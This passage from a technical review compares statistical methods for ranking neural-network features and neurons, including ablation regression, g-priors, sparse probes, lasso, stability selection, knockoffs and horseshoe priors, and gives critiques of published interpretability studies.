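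Regression can also work with fewer ablations than candidates. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the sentences in a prompt. It deletes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the model's original response on a log-odds scale and fits a lasso. One example used 32 ablations for 98 sentences. Across three datasets and two models, 32 ablations were enough to match or beat methods based on attention, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same approach for individual tokens.

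This works because most responses depend on only a few sentences. A g-prior would need the same sparsity. With g = 32 and the size-uniform prior, one of 98 sentences would have to explain about 35% of the variation over 32 ablations for the model containing only that sentence to be as probable as the model containing none. Two dominant sentences could each explain that much, but ten equally important ones could not.

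The published methods closest to a g-prior on an on/off table are Bayesian versions of LIME, which explains one prediction by altering the input and fitting a linear model to the results. Slack and colleagues give the coefficients independent normal priors with variance σ². If fair coin tosses set the on/off entries and the altered inputs are weighted equally, this is nearly a g-prior with g = n/4. With 100 altered inputs, their 95% intervals for LIME contained the values estimated from 10,000 inputs 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset. Those values are the best linear fit, so the test shows that the intervals account for sampling error but does not show whether a linear model describes the classifier well.

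*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses the prior to bring in outside knowledge, such as the results of another explanation method. Ordinary LIME, run three times with 100 altered images, gave three inconsistent explanations of the same picture of a dog. An informative prior makes repeated runs agree more, even if the prior is wrong. Both papers estimate coefficients but don't compute Bayes factors for sets of features.

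Adding interactions creates too many candidates again. Sixty latents have 1,770 pairs, so 200 ablations are no longer enough for ordinary least squares. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that few interactions matter and finds them with a sparse version of the transform above. For 100 features, it needs about 20,000 model runs. Butler and colleagues need about a tenth as many, because they found that important interactions usually involve features whose smaller combinations also matter. A Bayesian search could use this pattern by considering a pair only after one of its members has entered the equation.

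They also tested attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on history questions. Their method chose better heads to keep than an additive lasso did. Interactions, especially those within a layer, accounted for more of the variation in later layers.

### A posterior over ablations

Nam and colleagues use Bayes' rule without a regression. They start with equal probability for every on/off pattern, called a mask, and weight each mask by the odds that the masked network answers correctly:

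$$P(\text{mask} \mid \text{task, correct}) \propto \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

A mask with 95% accuracy gets 19 times the weight of one with 50%. A unit's probability of being on is then close to 1 if the task needs it, close to 0 if it interferes, and close to 1/2 if it is irrelevant. If units M and N back each other up, accuracy might be 95% when either is on and 50% when neither is. Each unit's probability of being on is then only 0.66, but the probability that at least one is on is 0.98. Near copies in a regression dilute each other's probabilities in the same way, and reporting probabilities for groups helps in both cases.

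These probabilities don't measure evidence the way a Bayes factor does. Bayes factors for a real effect grow exponentially with the number of examples. Testing each mask on more animals would estimate its accuracy more precisely but would not concentrate the distribution. The researchers chose the odds because using accuracy directly, as Bayes' rule would suggest, gave a distribution too flat to be useful.

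The network's task layer had 24 units, which gives 16.8 million possible masks. Scoring them all for 36 tasks took nearly 100 GPU-hours. A second network, trained to generate masks in proportion to their weight, came close to the exact answer with about 1% of the computing, but the researchers warn that it gets much harder to train as the number of units grows. They have tested the method only on this model.

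For larger networks, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a ranking directly. Each training step picks a random number k, softly switches off everything outside the current top k features, and adjusts the scores to preserve the network's answer. Because many features are off together, the scores can reflect joint effects that ablating one feature at a time misses. The method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

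A ranking that reproduced the intact network's logit difference at every k would score about 1, so the leading score of 5.6 means the selected parts often produce a much larger difference than the whole network does. The paper acknowledges this flaw in the measure and adds a second one based on whether the network still scores the right answer higher. The method also gives no probability that a feature matters.

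### Checking a ranking

The researcher can shuffle the outputs among the prompts and repeat the whole analysis, including any screening. If the features are unrelated to the output, the real top score has a 1 in 20 chance of beating the top scores from 19 shuffles. Outputs from tokens of the same text should move together, or the test will miss false discoveries caused by dependence. The idle neuron L would pass easily because it predicts the output, even though it doesn't drive it.

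Planting a feature in the network tests both the statistics and the claim that the feature drives the output, while simulating an output from real activations tests only the statistics. Shah and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which half of the airplane pictures carried a blue square. Adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Their method, COAR, used ten pairs of images with and without the square to pick out 25 components, and ablating those components restored accuracy to 84%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in documents, and their method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

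The researcher can also add a decoy column that the network cannot use, such as a noisy copy of an attention head's contribution calculated outside the network. If the decoy ranks near the top, other highly ranked features may correlate with the output without driving it.

Researchers can test whether a feature set still predicts the output by using new prompts, preferably from different templates. To test causal effects, they should use the regression to predict the results of ablations that were not used to fit it, as COAR and ContextCite do.

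Comparing the effects of ablating top-ranked and random features is only informative if the random ones are active. With 60 of 32,768 latents active, a latent picked at random has a 0.2% chance of being on, so almost any active latent would look important beside it. For each latent that their analysis linked to a token, Liu and Deng chose a control from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a matching norm. Ablating the linked latent changed the token's logit more than ablating the control in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. They tested each latent on the prompt where it was most active, so effects on ordinary prompts may be smaller.

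A larger drop in performance doesn't always mean a better list. When Gong and colleagues removed the three primary heads and the eight documented backups, accuracy fell to 71%. When they removed the primary heads with eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method instead of the backups, accuracy fell to 18%, but the resulting behavior was further from that produced by the documented removal.

Random ablations can also miss the combination that matters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore recommends adversarial sampling, which searches for especially damaging settings of the parts an explanation leaves out. It warns that simpler masking can underestimate how many parts a computation uses.

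If ablating a top-ranked feature doesn't change the output, the feature may be idle like L or have a backup like M. The researcher can ablate it together with the features most correlated with it, or hold possible backups at their original values so they cannot compensate. In GPT-2 small, holding the eight documented backups fixed after removing the primary heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

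## How do existing methods choose features, and what would Bayes factors add?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored a network's internal features with a g-prior. *Prior-data fitted networks for variable selection* uses a network to do the calculations but doesn't study the network itself. *How does academic performance affect self-efficacy?* (2026) combines g-priors with inclusion probabilities, but on education data.

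*Neural Feature Governance* (Ekwe, Shako and Fokoué, 2026) describes the Bayesian method closest to selection with g-priors, though it doesn't use a g-prior itself. The method gives each neuron an inclusion probability, calculates the most probable number of neurons for each layer and keeps that many of the highest-ranked neurons. On a task of recognizing handwritten digits, this left as few as 8% of the neurons. Because the method runs during training, the probabilities describe which neurons a new network can do without. They don't show which neurons an existing network uses for a particular output.

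The best available evidence therefore comes from other ways of choosing features.

### Finding the neurons that carry grammar

In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) looked for the neurons that carry grammatical properties such as tense and number. They studied 36 languages and the 768 outputs of the last layer of multilingual BERT, an early transformer. They built each set of neurons greedily, adding whichever neuron most improved predictions on held-out words, until the set had 50.

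Retraining a probe for every candidate would take about 37,000 fits per property. Their probe needs one. It treats the activations for each value of a property, such as past or present tense, as draws from a multivariate normal distribution. To get the distribution for a smaller set of neurons, they delete the other neurons' rows and columns from the means and covariances. (A g-prior has the same convenience, because the R² of every set follows from one table of covariances.)

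On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons captured most of the available information. Smaller sets might capture as much, because a greedy search can miss neurons that matter only together, like U and V, whose difference drives the output.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that activations are unlikely to be normally distributed. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) later compared their probe, which assumes that they are, with new probes on a scale where 1 means perfect information about the property and 0 means none. With all 768 neurons, the older probe averaged −1,067 because it assigned extremely high probabilities to its wrong answers. Yet it generally classified words more accurately than the new probes did. A model that assumes the wrong distribution can therefore be good at picking the more likely class but very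 bad at estimating how likely it is, which is a reason for caution about reading Bayes factors literally.

### An inclusion probability that isn't a posterior

Stańczak and colleagues' own probe looks much closer to Bayesian variable selection. It starts with equal probability for every set of neurons and learns a weight w for each one, which gives that neuron an inclusion probability of w/(1+w). But it maximizes the first of these two expressions, while Bayesian selection uses the terms of the second:

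$$\prod_{i=1}^n \sum_S P(S)\,p(y_i \mid S,\theta) \qquad\qquad \sum_S P(S)\int \prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid S,\theta_S)\,p(\theta_S)\,d\theta_S$$

In the first expression, the sum over sets is inside the product, so each example can draw a different set. In the second, one set has to account for all the examples, so evidence builds up. If {A} typically gives each recorded label a probability of 0.8 and {B} gives it 0.7, the posterior odds in favor of {A} after 100 examples are (0.8/0.7)¹⁰⁰, or about 630,000. With the first expression and their standard approximation, the odds stay at 1.14 regardless of the number of examples.

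In practice, the researchers multiplied the term that spreads probability over many sets by 0.01 because this worked slightly better. The odds are then 630,000 for any number of examples, as if there were always 100. The learned probabilities help train the probe, but they don't measure evidence. The researchers choose the final neurons with a greedy search on separate data.

The other difference is that all sets share one list of coefficients, θ. For six properties, the researchers compared this with retraining the probe for each set, on randomly chosen sets of neurons. The shared coefficients scored 0.04 with 10 neurons, 0.35 with 100 and 0.77 with 500, while the retrained ones scored 0.10, 0.52 and 0.79. Relative to retraining, sharing lowers the score most for small sets, which a ranking of features usually depends on. A g-prior avoids this loss because its closed form gives every set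 its own coefficients.

### Sparse probes

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained linear classifiers that could use at most k neurons. It probed seven models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties of text. For small k, it could prove that no other k neurons would fit better, but only among neurons that passed an initial filter. The filter scored each neuron separately by how much its average differed between the classes. U and V would probably not have passed.

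They also found that a neuron can be an excellent predictor and still be easy to misinterpret. One neuron distinguished the titles of scientific papers from other text almost perfectly on the probing data. In ordinary text, less than half of its activations were on titles, and most of the rest were on section headings. The probing data contained too few headings to reveal this, so a Bayes factor computed from the same data would have been just as misleading.

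In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of SAE latents as probe features, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. They then asked whether adding SAE probes to the five ordinary methods would help a researcher who tries several methods and uses whichever does best on validation data.

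On average, using SAE latents instead of the full activations didn't improve prediction. The researchers tried 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples and found no meaningful improvement at any of them, though they had expected interpretable latents to help most when examples were scarce. Selecting latents with a g-prior also relies on a few latents being enough, so there is little reason to expect it to predict better. The result matters less for ranking. An SAE loses some of the information in the full activations, so a method could find the right latents and still predict worse than the activations do.

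The case studies are more relevant to ranking. One latent separated ChatGPT's writing from people's well, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a period. Another latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but barely better than chance in French. Both would rightly have high Bayes factors on the original data, even though neither is what a researcher would hope to find.

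Kantamneni and colleagues' filter does have a flaw that a g-prior score avoids, because the difference between averages depends on a latent's scale. With balanced classes, a latent whose averages differ by d and whose overall standard deviation is s has

$$R^2 = \frac{d^2}{4s^2}$$

A latent with d = 2 and s = 5 has an R² of 0.04, and one with d = 0.5 and s = 0.5 has an R² of 0.25, yet the filter ranks the first higher. Ranking by correlation would fix this without Bayesian methods.

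Other studies have reported better results for SAE probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that these findings needn't conflict, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, which classifier they use and what they compare the probes with. For example, when Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary methods a good way of combining tokens.

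Newer tests still tend to score latents one at a time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) picks them by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a latent fired reduces uncertainty about the class. It repeats the selection within each training fold, so the validation examples don't affect which latents it chooses.

### The lasso on hundreds of thousands of neurons

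*H-Neurons* (2025) used logistic regression with a lasso penalty to look for neurons associated with hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact. It used the lasso because of a hypothesis that only a small fraction of neurons is responsible.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this approach on Gemma 3 4B, which gave them 348,160 candidates. The lasso picked between 4 and 10 neurons per dataset. On biomedical questions, eight neurons were enough to separate true answers from false ones very well. But the researchers also checked whether these were the only neurons that could do the job:

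- Of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the lasso left out.
- When they resampled the data from one dataset and repeated the selection, two lists of ten neurons typically shared about six.
- When they replaced the lasso with a ridge penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons stayed at the top.

When features are near copies, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and its output doesn't show that another would have worked as well. Bayesian selection would divide the inclusion probability among them, as it did for the copies of J, which better reflects the uncertainty about which one to choose.

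The interventions were less convincing. Suppressing nine selected neurons lowered the model's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, but suppressing random neurons in the same layers produced a drop more than half as large, to 48.2%.

*NeuroActiSep* (2026) suggests why the selection is so unstable. It finds that well-chosen neurons detect hallucinations better than random ones when the set is very small, but a few hundred random neurons recover much of the signal. If the signal is spread that widely, a huge number of feature sets will fit about equally well, and the posterior will be divided among them.

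### Repeating the selection on half the data

Stability selection addresses the lasso's instability by repeating the selection on many random halves of the data and keeping the features selected most often. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, used it to search 1,769,472 neurons for those associated with errors in the citations that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct generates. For each part of a citation, such as the title or the year, they fitted an elastic net, which combines lasso and ridge penalties, on 20 half-samples. They kept neurons that it selected more than 60% of the time and whose activity accompanied errors. This left between 30 and 224 neurons for each part.

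The method comes with a bound on the expected number of false selections, V. If a half-sample selects m neurons on average and the threshold is a frequency of π, then

$$E[V] \le \frac{m^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

With these figures, the bound is below 1 if m is less than about 595. The proof assumes all useless neurons are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful when some of them closely resemble useful ones. As a further check, Chen and colleagues shuffled the labels and repeated everything, and no neuron passed the threshold.

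The results of both checks are probably too favorable. The researchers asked the model for citations on 50 topics, using eight styles and three batch sizes. The model probably cited the same works repeatedly, so two half-samples would share much of their content, and shuffling the labels of individual citations would break up the repeats. Splitting and shuffling by topic would be safer.

To test causation, the researchers changed the selected neurons' activations and had the model write new citations. Suppressing the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, but with only about 100 citations per condition, that increase is little more than one standard error. Multiplying the same neurons' activations by four cut correct titles to 4.7%, but it also cut correct author lists from 17.5% to zero, which looks more like general damage than an effect specific to titles.

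### How knockoffs work

Knockoffs estimate how many false discoveries a list contains by putting fakes among the candidates:

1. For each feature, create a decoy that has the same relationship to the other features but was made without looking at the output.
2. Fit one model to all the features and decoys together, such as a logistic regression with a lasso penalty.
3. For each feature, compute W, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its decoy's coefficient.
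4. Find the smallest threshold t at which the following ratio is no higher than the target, and select the features with W of at least t.

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W \ge t}$$

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by a wide margin therefore estimates how many useless ones win by the same margin. If the decoys are constructed correctly, the expected share of false discoveries stays below the target, whatever the relationship between the features and the output. A g-prior can't guarantee this, because its probabilities depend on a model of the output.

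Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active latents from Pythia-70M in the study of film reviews. At a target of 10%, it set a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 latents. At most 11 latents can have scored below their decoys by 0.158 or more.

### What the knockoff study leaves open

The decoys are the weakest point. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the latents. But a sparse latent is exactly zero on many sentences and never negative, while a normal decoy is almost never zero and often negative. This difference makes them easy to tell apart, but the guarantee requires them to be indistinguishable. Enkhbayar mentions the normal approximation but also says the guarantee holds without assuming normality, which is true of knockoffs in general but not of these decoys. The actual false discovery rate could therefore be above or below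 10%.

A latent that misses the threshold may still carry information about sentiment, though Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 latents carry none. W was positive for 332 latents, so it was negative for at most 180. If uninformative latents split evenly between positive and negative W, at most about 360 are uninformative. At least 150 or so are then informative, and the selection has missed some of them.

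The paper also reports that the average W of selected latents is 5.4 times the average absolute W of rejected ones. Some gap is inevitable because W determined the selection. Selecting the top quarter of values from normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2.

Even the classifier's accuracy is hard to interpret. The paper reports the same 77.4% training accuracy for a model with the 129 selected latents and for one with all 512 latents and their decoys. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, an unpenalized linear fit would get about 57% of the training labels right with 129 columns and about 72% with 1,024. So 77.4% is about 20 points better than a fit to random labels for the small model, but only about 5 points better for the large one. Accuracy on new sentences would have resolved the ambiguity.

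The study also avoids having more features than examples by cutting the latents to 512. Enkhbayar's method needs this cut because it estimates the latents' covariances from the same sentences. With more latents than sentences, some combination of latents has no variance in the data, and the method then makes every decoy almost identical to its original. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) uses another version of knockoffs to select a network's input variables. That version requires at least twice as many examples as features, so 200 prompts would allow at most 100 features.

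Researchers can get around this with neural networks in a way they usually can't in genetics. Making decoys requires knowing the features' joint distribution but not the labels, so a researcher can estimate that distribution from activations on millions of unlabeled texts. If the labeled prompts come from the same source as those texts, 200 of them might be enough. Making realistic decoys for thousands of sparse latents would still be difficult.

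Knockoffs are also limited when few features matter. At a 10% target, the ratio must fall to 0.1 or below, which requires at least ten features to pass. If neuron J were the only one that mattered, the method would almost always select nothing, however strong the evidence for J.

### The horseshoe

The horseshoe prior gives every feature its own degree of shrinkage:

$$\beta_j \sim N(0,\; \sigma^2\tau^2\lambda_j^2), \qquad \lambda_j,\, \tau \sim \text{half-Cauchy}$$

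A half-Cauchy distribution peaks at zero and has a very long tail. The shared scale τ shrinks all the coefficients towards zero, but a large λ_j lets the coefficient of feature j escape most of this shrinkage. Because every coefficient has a proper prior, the horseshoe can handle singular feature sets, and it doesn't require a search through feature sets. Each sampling step takes roughly n²p multiplications. For 200 prompts and 32,768 latents, that is 1.3 billion multiplications, which take about a second.

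But the horseshoe never makes a coefficient exactly zero, so it gives no inclusion probabilities. A researcher can still rank features by how little the prior shrinks their coefficients. Published work on networks applies the horseshoe to weights during training. For example, *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) shrinks all the weights of a hidden unit together, which removes units the network doesn't need, and *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* (2026) puts a horseshoe prior on the parameters of networks that generate data.

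### The methods side by side

| Method | What it returns | What it guarantees | With more features than examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | One list, with coefficients | The right list in large samples, if useless features aren't too correlated with real ones | Works, but selects at most n features | Seconds to minutes |
| Stability selection | How often each feature is selected | A bound on false selections, if useless features are interchangeable | Works | 20 or more lasso fits |
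| Knockoffs | One list | A false discovery target, if the decoys are realistic | Needs outside data on how the features behave | Building the decoys, then one fit with 2p columns |
| Horseshoe | A distribution for each coefficient | Nothing about false discoveries | Works | Thousands of sampling steps |
| g-prior selection | Probabilities for features, groups and sets | The right set in large samples, if real features are strong and not collinear | Works once the researcher deals with singular sets | Minutes to hours, with repeated runs |

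Bayes factors add little when there is a single strong feature. If J is the only one of 32,768 neurons that matters, a ranking by correlation on 100 prompts puts it first about 90% of the time. So does the lasso, because it selects the most correlated feature first. If the researcher shuffles the outputs many times, the highest correlation of any neuron is at least as high as J's original correlation in about 10% of the shuffles. The g-prior gives odds of six to one against J. Either result is a reason to collect more prompts, but shuffling doesn't require a prior.

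The neurons U and V, which predict the output well only as a pair, are a better example of what Bayes factors add. By chance, about 3,800 useless neurons would correlate more strongly with the output than either U or V does alone, so a filter that keeps the top few hundred would probably discard both, and the lasso would select many useless neurons before either of them. The g-prior strongly favors the pair, but a sampler has to find it first. Whether Bayes factors are worth the extra computing depends heavily on how often such pairs occur in real networks, which nobody appears to have measured.

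Unlike g-priors, the simpler methods also have a record on real networks. They work directly with class labels and have handled more than a million neurons. Many of the failures in these studies came from prompts that contained a misleading pattern or from signals spread over many neurons, and Bayes factors would not fix either problem. The g-prior did beat the lasso in the gene simulation, but the output there was generated from a linear equation in only four genes.

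Ranking neurons by correlation and checking the ranking against shuffled outputs is a sensible first choice for finding a few to ablate. Bayes factors are more useful for judging whether one neuron could replace another, or whether a second neuron adds anything to the first. Enkhbayar's data would suit a direct comparison of the two methods. It has 4,096 sentences and only 512 latents, so a g-prior can be used with any set of latents.
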